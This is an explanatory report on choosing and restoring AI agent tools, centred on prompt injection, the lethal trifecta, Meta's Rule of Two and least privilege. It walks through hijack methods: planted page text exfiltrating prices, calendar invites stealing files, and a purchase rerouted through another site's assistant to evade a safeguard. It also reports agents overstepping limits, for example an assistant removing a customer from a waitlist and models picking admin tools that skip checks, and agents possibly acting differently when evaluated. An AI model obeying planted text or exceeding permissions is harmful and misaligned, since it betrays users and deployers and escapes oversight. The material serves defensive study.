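# Which tools to grant AI agents, and when to re-enable withheld capabilities

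## What an agent's tools are, and how a web page can take control of them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading their results. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as fetching a web page, running code or sending an email. A language model by itself only produces text, so an agent can act only through its tools. Whoever deploys the agent chooses those tools, and sometimes withholds one because of the harm it could do or removes one after a bad test. The deployer then has to decide what would justify giving it back.

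### How an agent works through a task

The deployer's software first sends the model a text that contains standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request. The model replies with more text. If the reply is a tool request (the tool's name, plus details such as a web address), ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the end of the text. The model then receives the whole text again and writes its next reply, which may be another tool request. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a summary of what recent emails say about an event. The agent searches the mailbox, retrieves the messages, writes the summary and saves it to a file, with a separate tool call for each step that reaches outside the model.

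Consider an invented case, a manufacturer's purchasing assistant. It reads supplier email, looks up supplier web pages, consults an internal database of the prices the manufacturer pays, and sends replies. In a test, one web page made it send price data to an outside address, and the manufacturer took the web-fetch tool away. The test ran like this:

1. A buyer asks the assistant to answer a supplier's email about a valve order, after checking the delivery time on the supplier's website. The model requests the email, and the software adds it to the text.
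2. The model requests the web page. The software downloads it and adds its contents below the buyer's request. Among the product details is a passage that the testers planted, which a human visitor might never notice.
3. The passage leads the model to treat a new errand as part of the job: collect the prices that competing suppliers charge, and send them to an address the testers control. The model's next reply is a request to query the price database.
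4. The software runs the query, since the assistant has permission to make it. The prices join the text.
5. The model requests an email that contains the prices, and the email tool sends it. The assistant then answers the supplier, and the buyer sees a finished job.

The database answered a permitted query and the email tool delivered a message, so nothing malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. The testers didn't need a password to the manufacturer's systems.

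A prompt injection is text that someone places in what an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. It is indirect when it arrives in fetched content rather than from the user. A hijack is a prompt injection that succeeds, and exfiltration is moving private data to a place the attacker can read. The attacker does not need to own the website. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, points out that hostile text can appear in user reviews or in third-party content on a legitimate page.

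Hijacks like this one work on real products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on the agent in the company's Atlas browser. A model that OpenAI had trained to find such weaknesses planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and, instead of writing the reply, sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. OpenAI found this attack in its own testing and then trained the agent against it, so the case shows that such a hijack was possible, but not how often one happens to users.

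OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) analyses these attacks using two terms from software security, source and sink. A source is a way to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An attacker needs both. For the purchasing assistant, the web page was the source and the email tool was the sink. (When private data is also in reach, the combination is called the "lethal trifecta".) Supplier email is a second source, since anyone can write to the assistant, and it stayed open when the manufacturer removed web fetching.

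### Why the model cannot simply ignore the page

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given tokens x₁, …, xₙ, it computes a probability P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) for every possible next token. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step. The deployer's instructions, the buyer's request, the supplier's email and the web page are all in that one sequence. Markers can show where the web page begins and ends, but the markers are tokens too, so they affect the output only through what the model learned in training. Developers train models to give little weight to commands inside a web page, which creates a strong tendency but does not enforce the separation.

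Databases had a problem that looks much the same, called SQL injection. Suppose a web form asks for a supplier's name, and the program behind it pastes the visitor's answer into a command in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database run it, and so read or erase the whole price table. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program gives the database a command with an empty slot and supplies the visitor's text separately, as a value for the slot. The database never interprets that value as part of the command.

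A language model has no such slot. This is the central point of *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). He had noticed that security professionals with experience of web applications often assumed the two problems were alike. The assumption is dangerous because it suggests that a complete fix exists and developers need only apply it. The usual defences, such as marking the untrusted text or training the model to rank instructions above data, add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not itself make one.

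Christodorescu and colleagues note that security engineers build guarantees on a small set of components that behave predictably, such as a processor feature that prevents code in a given region of memory from executing. An agent's security rests partly on its model, and a model trained never to do something will still do it with some probability, which depends on the input. A check that blocks 99% of forbidden requests still lets 1% through, and an attacker can search for those. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. Real attackers can do better, because they can revise the text after each failure.

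A flat rule that the agent must never act on instructions it finds in content would be too strict, because users want agents to act on some of them. A supplier's page might state that quotation requests must include a part number and a delivery postcode, and a useful purchasing assistant would comply. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to summarise one software issue, finds on the page that it depends on another, and summarises both. Tool descriptions are also outside text that changes what an agent does, and an agent that ignored them could not use its tools. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a welcome adjustment from a hijack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents cannot reliably establish an instruction's origin.

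Filters that look for hostile text have a related problem. David C warns against blocking known phrases, since an attacker can reword an attack endlessly. OpenAI reports that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the kind of manipulation fraudsters use on employees, and that filters classifying incoming text usually miss them. It cites an email attack that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email looked like routine office correspondence about a restructuring, and in testing it worked 50% of the time with one particular user request. To catch such a message, a filter would have to detect a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

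### Whether a complete fix is likely

On 8 December 2025 David C argued from how language models process text that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated", whereas programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries. Two weeks later OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", comparing it to scams, which persist however much people learn about them. OpenAI still expects to keep reducing the risk through continued hardening, which means changes to the model or the system around it that make hijacks rarer or less harmful. Because OpenAI sells the agent in question, its admission that a full solution is unlikely runs against its commercial interest and deserves some weight.

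Guidance from 2026 takes the same position. In March OpenAI advised developers to design systems so that manipulation does limited damage even when it succeeds. In June Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation for people who build on its browser, said that because language models are probabilistic, it is "impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself". A companion page, last updated on 1 September, still describes instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens. On 20 August the NCSC issued interim advice that, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, told organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards inside a model or agent framework.

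These statements still allow for models to get much better at resisting attacks. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, though it gives no count. It also expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human employee does, but says that using such a model will not always be feasible or affordable. Human employees do fall for fraud, so some hijacks would succeed even against that model. The pessimism also applies only to the model. An assistant that cannot send anything outside the company cannot send prices to an attacker, however persuasive the page. That is why the choice of tools matters so much, and why David C wants designers to concentrate on safeguards that do not depend on a language model.

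### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The operating system let Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, write to its own directory so that it could store usage statistics in a file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing records were lost.

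According to Hardy, the compiler was vulnerable because it held authority from two sources, the company and the user, and could not indicate which it was using for a given action. A confused deputy is a program whose authority is misused by a party that lacks it. Hardy proposed replacing file names with capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the trick would fail because the user had none for the billing file.

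The purchasing assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It has the manufacturer's permission to read prices and send mail, but whoever wrote a web page it reads does not. The software that runs a database query can't tell whether the page or the buyer's request prompted it. Hardy could fix the compiler by tying each action to the right authority. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because the page's text and the buyer's request mix inside the model, where no such tie exists. His practical rule for judging the stakes is to assume that a successful attacker can do whatever they could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He also passes on a suggestion, from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email would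 then have only the access one would give the stranger.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts describe a similar hypothetical scenario in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. The organisation is slow to notice because the logs record these as the actions of a trusted agent. An investigator at the invented manufacturer would have the same trouble, since the email with the prices came from the assistant's own account.

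### Mistakes and overstepping

Besides the risk of hijacks, another reason to withhold a tool is that agents make mistakes with no attacker involved. They misread ambiguous requests and make up plausible information when they don't know something. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that an agent with lookup tools may still answer from what it learned in training, often without any sign that it has done so. The purchasing assistant could attach the wrong price list to a reply or send a price list to the wrong supplier.

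The remaining reason is overstepping, in which the agent pursues its assigned task by means that its user or deployer did not allow. The agencies give the example of an agent that is assigned to keep a system running and disables security updates because they require restarts. Security researchers call this specification gaming. In August 2026, ABC News reported an actual case, in which an AI assistant reserved gym classes further ahead than the booking system's rules permitted. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote in a notice the next day that the assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not undo the removal. The notice mentions no attacker. Six days before the ABC report, the NCSC had warned of unauthorised actions by frontier models during evaluations on the open internet, according to the UK Defence Journal.

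The same event can have any of the three causes. Suppose a purchasing assistant emails a supplier a table of competing suppliers' prices. A planted passage may have hijacked the assistant, the assistant may have attached the wrong file, or it may have disclosed the prices as a bargaining move because the buyer asked for the best possible deal. A log that records only the outgoing email would look the same in each case.

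Each cause needs a different kind of test. A test for hijacks gives the agent hostile text and counts how often the attack succeeds. It reveals little about mistakes or overstepping. Mistakes arise in ordinary work, whereas an attacker searches for the input that causes the worst result. A test for overstepping would give the agent a task that is easier to finish by breaking a rule. Such tests are difficult because agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn.

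Limits outside the model work better across different causes of a harmful action. If the email tool refuses every recipient except the supplier whose message the assistant is answering, it blocks stray emails to anyone else, whatever prompted them. Such limits can still fail, and the NCSC's August advice warns, according to Infosecurity Magazine, that agents may discover weaknesses in the technical controls around them. The email limit also would not stop the assistant from disclosing competitors' prices to the supplier it is bargaining with. If the manufacturer hardens the assistant until planted web pages no longer hijack it, the manufacturer has a reason to reconsider the web-fetch tool but has still learned nothing about how the assistant bargains.

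## What each kind of tool adds to the risk

To steal the price data, the testers needed the purchasing assistant to read their page, query the price database and send a message out. If it had lacked any one of those abilities, the prices would have stayed inside the company. The danger of a tool depends on which other tools the agent has, so a deployer has to judge them as a set.

Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named the combination that makes such thefts possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found the problem, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. Almost all the vendors fixed their product promptly, usually by closing the route through which data left, which did not require making the model immune to hostile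 text. Users who combine tools from different suppliers can't count on such a fix, because no single vendor controls the combination.

The trifecta describes theft and leaves out other damage. In the attack that OpenAI found on its Atlas browser, the agent sent a resignation letter, and no secret had to leave for the harm to occur. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers such cases. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injections reliably, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

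- **Untrusted input:** the agent can process text that an attacker may have written.
- **Sensitive access:** the agent can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- **Outside effect:** the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something that persists, such as a file, an order or a database record. A session ends when the agent starts again with an empty context (the text the model receives at each step). If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta wants the agent to be supervised by a human or through another reliable check.

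Suppose the manufacturer let the purchasing assistant update the price database but stopped it from sending anything outside the company. The trifecta would be incomplete, since no data could leave. The Rule of Two would still forbid the arrangement, because a supplier's email could lead the assistant to overwrite the prices. Sensitive access under the rule also includes access to production systems, which a hijacked agent could damage without reading any private data.

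Meta illustrates the rule with a hypothetical Email-Bot that reads an inbox and sends replies. A spam message could make it forward the inbox to an attacker. The developer can prevent this by letting the bot process mail only from trustworthy senders, by running it where it can't reach sensitive data, or by requiring a person to check drafts to anyone but trusted recipients. Each restriction removes a different part of what the user wanted.

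The idea has a precedent in Google's Chromium browser project. Under its guidance since 2019, programmers should combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (Willison, 2025, in *Chromium Docs*). A programmer can often comply by choosing a safer language, which users never notice, but an agent's deployer has no equally painless choice.

### Search and page fetching

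A page-fetching tool can leak data, even though it appears only to read. A web address can contain almost any text after the site's name, and the site's owner can see every address that visitors request. If a hijacked assistant requests a page on the attacker's site and includes a price in the address, the attacker has the price as soon as the request arrives, regardless of what page comes back.

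Zenity Labs' *Sure, Let AI Browse the Internet* treats browsing as two vulnerabilities, a way in for instructions and a way out for data. By removing web fetching, the manufacturer closed one way in and one way out. The testers got the prices out by email, but if the manufacturer had removed the email tool and kept web fetching, the same attack could have sent them out through the fetch tool. Willison adds that loading an image, or showing a link for the user to click, can also pass data to an attacker. An agent with no fetch tool may therefore still leak data if its chat window displays images from addresses the model writes.

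Search adds a narrower risk because the request goes to a search company, not to a site the attacker chose. The results still contain text written by strangers, and the query still leaves the deployer's systems. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in January 2026, describes how the company got chat data out of an AI browser through an ordinary search engine. It also describes a test in which personalised search results revealed the user's location. A search tool that runs under the user's own account can therefore supply private data too.

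### Code execution and files

Code execution with outbound access can replace most other tools. A short program can download a page, submit a form or upload a file. If the program can find a password or an access key, it can also log in to a mail service or a database. If a manufacturer removed web fetching but left the assistant able to run code with outbound access, the assistant could still write a program to fetch a page, and it might do so just to finish its task, without any attacker involved. A list of an agent's tools is therefore a poor guide to what the agent can do unless it also includes what the code can reach.

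Code execution is much safer without outbound network access. The program can still alter or delete anything in its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and read any private files the deployer has put there. It can't send those files to an attacker itself, but another tool might. Willison's collection of posts tagged "lethal-trifecta" (2025) includes a demonstration of this by the security firm PromptArmor, in which a hostile web page led the agent in Antigravity, Google's programming tool, to gather credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out through a browser that the tool also controlled.

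File access exposes an agent to sensitive data, and often to untrusted input too, because many of a company's files come from outsiders. A supplier's PDF catalogue can contain planted text, just as a web page can. Trail of Bits used a PDF and a page of text on the code-hosting site GitHub to make an agent say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon and recommend a company that doesn't exist. Read access alone doesn't let the agent send files anywhere, but write access lets a hijacked agent destroy or falsify records, and on a personal computer it can lead to much worse harm.

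### Accounts, memory and third-party tool servers

An email account has all three properties by itself. Anyone can write to it, it contains private correspondence, and it can send messages. Under the *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), developers should separate untrusted data from sensitive data. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, noted that this is difficult with email because spam and private mail arrive in the same inbox. An email account can also give access to other accounts, because many services send password resets and one-time codes to it. Calendars and chat services have the same three properties, since outsiders can send invitations and messages to them.

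An agent's memory consists of notes that the software keeps from one session to the next. These notes can preserve private details, as well as hostile text that remains after the page it came from is gone. A July 2026 preprint listed by the University of Washington's Security and Privacy Research Lab found that instructions planted in memory files could attack both the current session and later ones, with results that varied by system, model and the attacker's goal.

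Third-party tool servers give an agent tools that someone else wrote, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Willison objects that MCP encourages users to mix tools without considering what the tools can do together. Sometimes a single server provides a risky combination. GitHub's official server could read public issue reports that anyone might have written, access private code repositories, and publish proposed changes containing private data. The server's tool descriptions also count as untrusted input.

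| Tool | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Outside effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Yes, in the results | If results are personalised | Yes, the query leaves |
| Page fetching | Yes | If it can reach internal or logged-in pages | Yes, the requested address carries data |
| Browser with the user's logins | Yes | Yes, every open account | Yes |
| Code execution, no outbound access | If it opens files from outsiders | Whatever is in the sandbox | Changes inside the sandbox only |
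| Code execution, outbound access | Yes, it can download anything | Whatever it can reach or log in to | Yes |
| Reading files | If outsiders supplied any of them | Yes | No |
| Reading and writing files | If outsiders supplied any of them | Yes | Yes, it can alter records |
| Email and similar accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Memory | Yes, if it stores outside text | Yes, if it stores private details | Changes what the agent does later |
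| Third-party tool server | Yes, including tool descriptions | Depends on the server | Depends on the server |

The purchasing assistant still has all three properties it had before its test. It reads untrusted supplier email, has access to a sensitive price database, and sends replies outside the company. Removing web fetching therefore did not bring it within the Rule of Two.

### What researchers found in agentic browsers

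An agentic browser is a web browser with an agent built in, which can read pages and often click and type as the user would. When the user is logged in to a bank, a mail service and a shop, the agent may be able to use them all. Ordinary browsers keep such sites apart with the same-origin policy. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, define the origin of a page w as

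o(w) = (scheme, host, port)

The scheme is the connection type, such as encrypted or unencrypted web traffic. The host is the site's name, and the port is a number that identifies the service on that host. A script on one page may read another page's data only if the two pages have the same origin, meaning all three match. A hostile site open in one tab therefore can't read a bank's page open in another.

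The same-origin policy restricts scripts, but it doesn't stop an agent from reading a bank's page, keeping the text in its context and later typing it into a form on another site. The browser treats this like a person copying and pasting, which the policy has always allowed.

Trail of Bits sorted the resulting failures into four classes. Injection brings outside text into the conversation. "Context in" brings in private data from the sites the user visits. "Context out" uses the conversation in a request that outsiders can observe. "Reverse context in" changes the user's accounts or browsing history based on the conversation. The first three classes closely match the lethal trifecta, and the last resembles the state changes that Meta added.

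Trail of Bits built attacks from these classes. Injection alone planted false information. Injection with "reverse context in" silently logged a user in to an attacker-controlled account, where the user might then enter private details. Adding "context in" and "context out" to an injection let the testers steal data from another site where the user was logged in. A hostile direct message on Instagram led an agent to disclose contact names or snippets of other messages. Trail of Bits doesn't name the products, because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, and it doesn't give the number of browsers or any success rates. Its report shows that the attacks worked on real products, but not how widely.

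For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products in late January and early February 2026: Brave Leo AI, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Perplexity Comet. They built test websites and gave each agent the same kinds of request by hand. Four of the agents (Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome, Claude and Comet) read content from a different site embedded in the page. All seven saw pages as the logged-in user did, although Atlas in Agent Mode needed the user to turn on its logged-in setting. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude could also read passwords that the screen showed as dots.

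Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated a complete theft of data across sites only on Atlas in Agent Mode. They found the preconditions for the same attack in Chrome, Claude and Comet, but those agents refused a simple request to do what the page instructed. The researchers did not search for more persuasive attacks, and they recorded what each agent did, which doesn't always reveal what it could do. A refusal may come from how the browser is built or only from the model's training, which a cleverer attack might overcome.

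Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings and gave thoughtful answers, according to the paper. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied by publication. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner reply, in effect, that researchers regularly find new working injections, so if a browser relies on the model to refuse them, its same-origin policy is only as strong as that refusal. They recommend that users avoid agentic browsers for now.

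Wang and colleagues measured the problem on a larger scale. Their benchmark pairs ten categories of page that hold private data with five categories of page that might receive it, and they ran it on five agentic browsers and six language models. Data crossed between sites at what they call non-trivial rates, with and without an attacker. In one harmless-looking case, a user asks for a summary of a page that embeds another site's content, and the agent writes the summary, including private details, into a text box on the outer page. Hardening a model against hostile instructions would not prevent this leak, because it involves no hostile instructions.

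Wang and colleagues then added a layer to BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, that labels data with its origin and asks the user before the agent writes it to a different origin. On their benchmark, violations fell to zero. But the layer doesn't cover leaks within a single site. *SPIDES* (2026), a paper on controlling how information flows through browser agents, describes a test scenario in which a direct message tells the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. The address and the profile are on the same social network, so a rule about origins wouldn't flag the copying. The Instagram attack by Trail of Bits is the same kind of attack.

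Zenity demonstrated working hijacks of the browsers in which Roesner and Kohlbrenner had found only the preconditions. In March 2026 it disclosed that a calendar invitation could make the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser read local files and send them to an attacker while giving the user the expected reply. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026) reports that a related attack could steal credentials from the password manager 1Password, and that Perplexity fixed the underlying problem before publication. According to Zenity, 1Password traced the cause to Perplexity's browser, not its own product.

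On 5 August 2026, at the Black Hat security conference, Zenity presented a wider set of attacks on Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Edge with Copilot, Comet and the Claude browser extension. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports more than 20 security issues in total. After a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter, hidden text on the page led it to message every contact in the user's WhatsApp account. According to SC Media, the researchers also made Gemini delete rented cloud servers and made the Claude extension send phishing emails. The extension could also log in to accounts that required a one-time code, by waiting for the code to arrive by email. On Comet, the calendar invitation could now take over the whole computer in about five seconds, because the agent could write local files as well as read them.

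In another test, OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing an Amazon purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant to make the purchase, and the assistant complied, Gulf News reports. So a chat box on a website can give an agent an ability that its developer had withheld.

According to SC Media, only Google fixed every flaw Zenity reported to it. The other vendors said they could not reproduce some of the flaws, did not think them worth fixing, or had seen them before, though Perplexity did fix the file-access flaw. According to Gulf News, OpenAI responded that it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year, and by the time of the conference it had announced Atlas's retirement. In *PleaseFix*, Bargury (2026) calls these weaknesses "design choices, not vulnerabilities". He says Atlas gives up the same-origin policy, Comet opens the user's files,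 Claude runs scripts on any website, and Gemini and Edge can reach services on the user's own machine.

Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results, and the press accounts omit the number of failed attempts. They also disagree about which browser did best: SC Media favours Chrome with Gemini, while Gulf News reports that the researchers found Atlas the most strongly protected. Without success rates from a common test, neither ranking should guide a purchase. The case against giving an agent a logged-in browser is still strong, because separate teams using different methods found the same weakness. Attacks can also come through browser extensions as well as web pages. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes a malicious extension that could hijack AI features in five products.

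### Where the Rule of Two falls short

Meta's original diagram labeled each pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, thought the rule was the best practical advice available but objected to that label, because an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even if it can't reach private data or private systems. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that sensitive access is meant to include any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without it can write and communicate freely only somewhere unimportant, such as a tight sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

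Ayzenberg's reply defends the rule but makes it harder to apply. If the manufacturer cut the purchasing assistant off from the price database, the assistant could still send a supplier an order or an insult from the company's address. Ayzenberg counts the company's mailbox as a sensitive system, so the assistant would still have all three properties. By that standard, few useful agents would lack sensitive access, and the deployer has to decide which systems count as sensitive before applying the rule.

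The other pairs can do harm too. An assistant that reads supplier pages and the price database, but can't send or change anything, can still mislead the buyer. If a planted passage makes it report new bank details for a supplier, the buyer may pay the attacker. Meta counts misinformation in an agent's answer among the less serious consequences of prompt injection, which seems too lenient for an agent that advises on payments. An agent with sensitive access and outside effect, but no untrusted input, can still make mistakes or overstep its task. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against mistakes or excessive privileges.

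Keeping untrusted input out is difficult in practice. Meta gives the example of a programming agent that works on internal systems and reads only material whose authorship the company has checked. Bargury doubts this would work for code, because most contributions have no cryptographic signature to prove who wrote them. Email has a similar weakness, because an attacker who takes over a trusted supplier's account can write from a trusted address.

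The order in which an agent gains and loses properties also affects the risk. Meta allows an agent's combination of properties to change during a session, as long as the change blocks the path from hostile text through sensitive access to an outside effect. An agent might search the open web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. But it would be dangerous to restore email in the same session after an assistant has read a hostile page and the price database, because the planted instruction and the prices are still in its context. The deployer therefore has to count every property the agent has had during the session, including those it has lost.

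An agent's memory persists when a new session clears its context. Bargury asked whether "changing state" includes the agent's own internal state, and thought it would have to for agents with a lasting scratchpad. If it does not, an agent could satisfy the rule in every session and still be successfully attacked. It could read a hostile page in one session, save the page's instruction in its notes, and act on it in a later session with access to private data and email.

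A design can satisfy Meta's rule and still fail, for example when a user approves a warning without reading it. Meta says that compliance is not "a finish line" and presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the principle that a program gets only the access its current task needs.

The rule also considers only whether a property is present, not how much of it there is. The purchasing assistant has all three properties with or without its web-fetch tool, so the rule would require supervision either way and doesn't help decide whether to restore the tool. But restoring it would add risk. Anyone who can place text on a page the assistant visits could try to hijack it, and unless the manufacturer restricted which addresses the tool could fetch, the assistant could again send prices out without email.

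## Choosing the smallest set of tools for a task

The hard part of applying least privilege is finding out what access a task needs. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) formalize the principle by defining T_q as the smallest set of actions that fulfils a user's request q, where an action includes its details, such as the recipient of an email. Any action outside T_q exceeds the agent's proper privilege. They acknowledge that T_q is often unknown in advance, so a deployer has to approximate it with a list of tools that covers the task and allows little else.

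### From the task to the tool list

For the purchasing assistant, the procedure might go like this:

1. Write down the task, narrowly enough that a reader could tell whether a given action belongs to it. "Handle supplier correspondence" would justify almost any tool. "Answer suppliers' questions about open orders, and check delivery times on their websites" would not.
2. List the actions the task can't do without. The assistant has to read the message it is answering, find a delivery time, sometimes look up what the manufacturer pays that supplier for a part, and send a reply. It has no need to search old mail, change a price or see what other suppliers charge.
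3. Match each action to the weakest tool that performs it. A lookup that returns one supplier's price for one part can replace open-ended queries to the price database. A tool that only answers the current message can replace one that writes to any address. If the company's order system already holds delivery times, the assistant may not need the web at all.
4. Remove every other tool, including those that someone kept because they might come in useful.
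5. End each grant when its step is done. Once the assistant has the price it needs, it can lose the price lookup until the next request.

The third step can be real work, because the weakest suitable tool may not exist until someone builds it.

A deployer has to judge tools as a set, and *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) applies the same reasoning across several agents. An agent may be unable to open sensitive data but have the authority to approve someone else's access. Two agents can also combine their permissions if one writes where the other reads. Suppose the purchasing assistant could update supplier records, and a separate agent paid invoices using the bank details in those records. A hijacked assistant could redirect payments without having a payment tool. Parisel's argument is theoretical, but it suggests an easy addition after the fourth step: checking which other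 agents read what this one writes.

### Hiding tools until a task needs them

A deployer can also make the tool list change as the task proceeds. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, describe a program that decides before each step which tools the model may see. They call the method risk-aware causal gating. The deployer describes each tool by what it requires, what it produces and how risky it is. Reading is low risk, reversible changes are medium, and actions that are irreversible or reach outsiders, such as sending and paying, are high. The program then looks for the chain of tools from the present state to the goal that has the lowest score:

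score = number of tools in the chain + λ × sum of their risk penalties

The penalties are 0 for low risk, 1 for medium and 4 for high, and λ sets how long a detour the program will take to avoid a risky tool. The program shows the model only what comes next in the chain, and shows it a risky tool only after a trusted step has recorded permission for that tool. If a user asks the agent to reply to a colleague's email, the sending tool stays hidden until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If the user asks only for a summary, the sending tool never appears. When no trusted step can supply the permission, the program stops and requests human help.

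Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 tasks with 100 simulated calendar, email and file tools. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looked useful before the agent had permission to use it. They planted three versions of an attack in each of those 80 tasks, for a total of 240 attempts per method. The agent was a simple program that followed any planted instruction if the necessary tool was visible to it, so it represents the worst case.

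| Tools the agent could see | Risky tools visible per step | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| The ten that best matched the request's keywords | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Those whose requirements were met | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
| The next ones on the shortest path to the goal | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| Risk-aware causal gating, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |
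| Risk-aware causal gating, λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0% | 89% |

Cutting the list from 100 tools to the ten most relevant stopped none of the attacks, because a dangerous tool can also be relevant. In the last row, a badly chosen λ led the program to select a short, risky chain that it had no permission for. It then stopped, and so failed half of the tasks that called for a risky action.

Iyer and Babu then let seven commercial and open models choose the tools. With shortest-path filtering, every model made the attacker's call in 25% of attempts. With gating, none did, and all seven completed every task that needed a risky action. Gating used about 17% more tokens, partly because it sometimes adds a confirmation step.

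The zeros are expected, since an agent cannot call a tool that the software withholds. The 25% also reflects the choice of tasks, because 20 of the 80 offered a dangerous shortcut. Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks and the attacks themselves and have not yet tried the method on anyone else's benchmark. Hiding risky tools did not reduce the number of completed tasks, at least with simulated tools and accurate descriptions, and this result is more informative. The protection also depends on who can record a permission. When attackers could forge one with planted text, attacks again succeeded 25% of the time.

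Gating might not have protected the manufacturer's prices. The assistant has to send a reply in almost every task, so the program would eventually reveal the email tool. Iyer and Babu say their method doesn't prevent misuse of a tool once the agent has permission for it. The reply-only tool from the third step would protect the prices better. Gating helps most with tools that the current task doesn't need.

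### Agents that choose a stronger tool than they need

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured how well a deployer can rely on an agent to use tools with ordinary privileges when tools with broader privileges are also available. They wrote 544 scenarios in eight fields, from databases to healthcare. Each scenario gave the agent three tools of each kind, and any of the six could complete the task alone. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this, since an agent has a good reason to choose a broader tool if the ordinary ones can't do the job.

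Every ordinary tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, the first time the agent called it, and worked on the next try. The powerful tools worked at once. Yang and colleagues counted the scenarios in which the agent used a powerful tool within five turns while an ordinary one was still untried. In one case, a user asked a small model to enrol a student in a biology course. The enrolment tool returned an error message with an instruction to retry because its service was briefly unreachable, but the model called an administrator's tool that skipped all the enrolment checks.

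Six of the eleven models tested did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Tool failures made a large difference even to the careful models. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but used one in 13 more after trying one ordinary tool and in another 35 after trying two. Because the test guaranteed that ordinary tools would fail at first, its rates probably overstate how often this happens where tools are reliable. They are more relevant when ordinary tools fail, such as when a supplier's website is down and the agent can also run code.

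Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce its use of unnecessarily powerful tools. One such method cut a Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, yet the model's use of these tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because the user's request in these scenarios is harmless, so the model has nothing to refuse.

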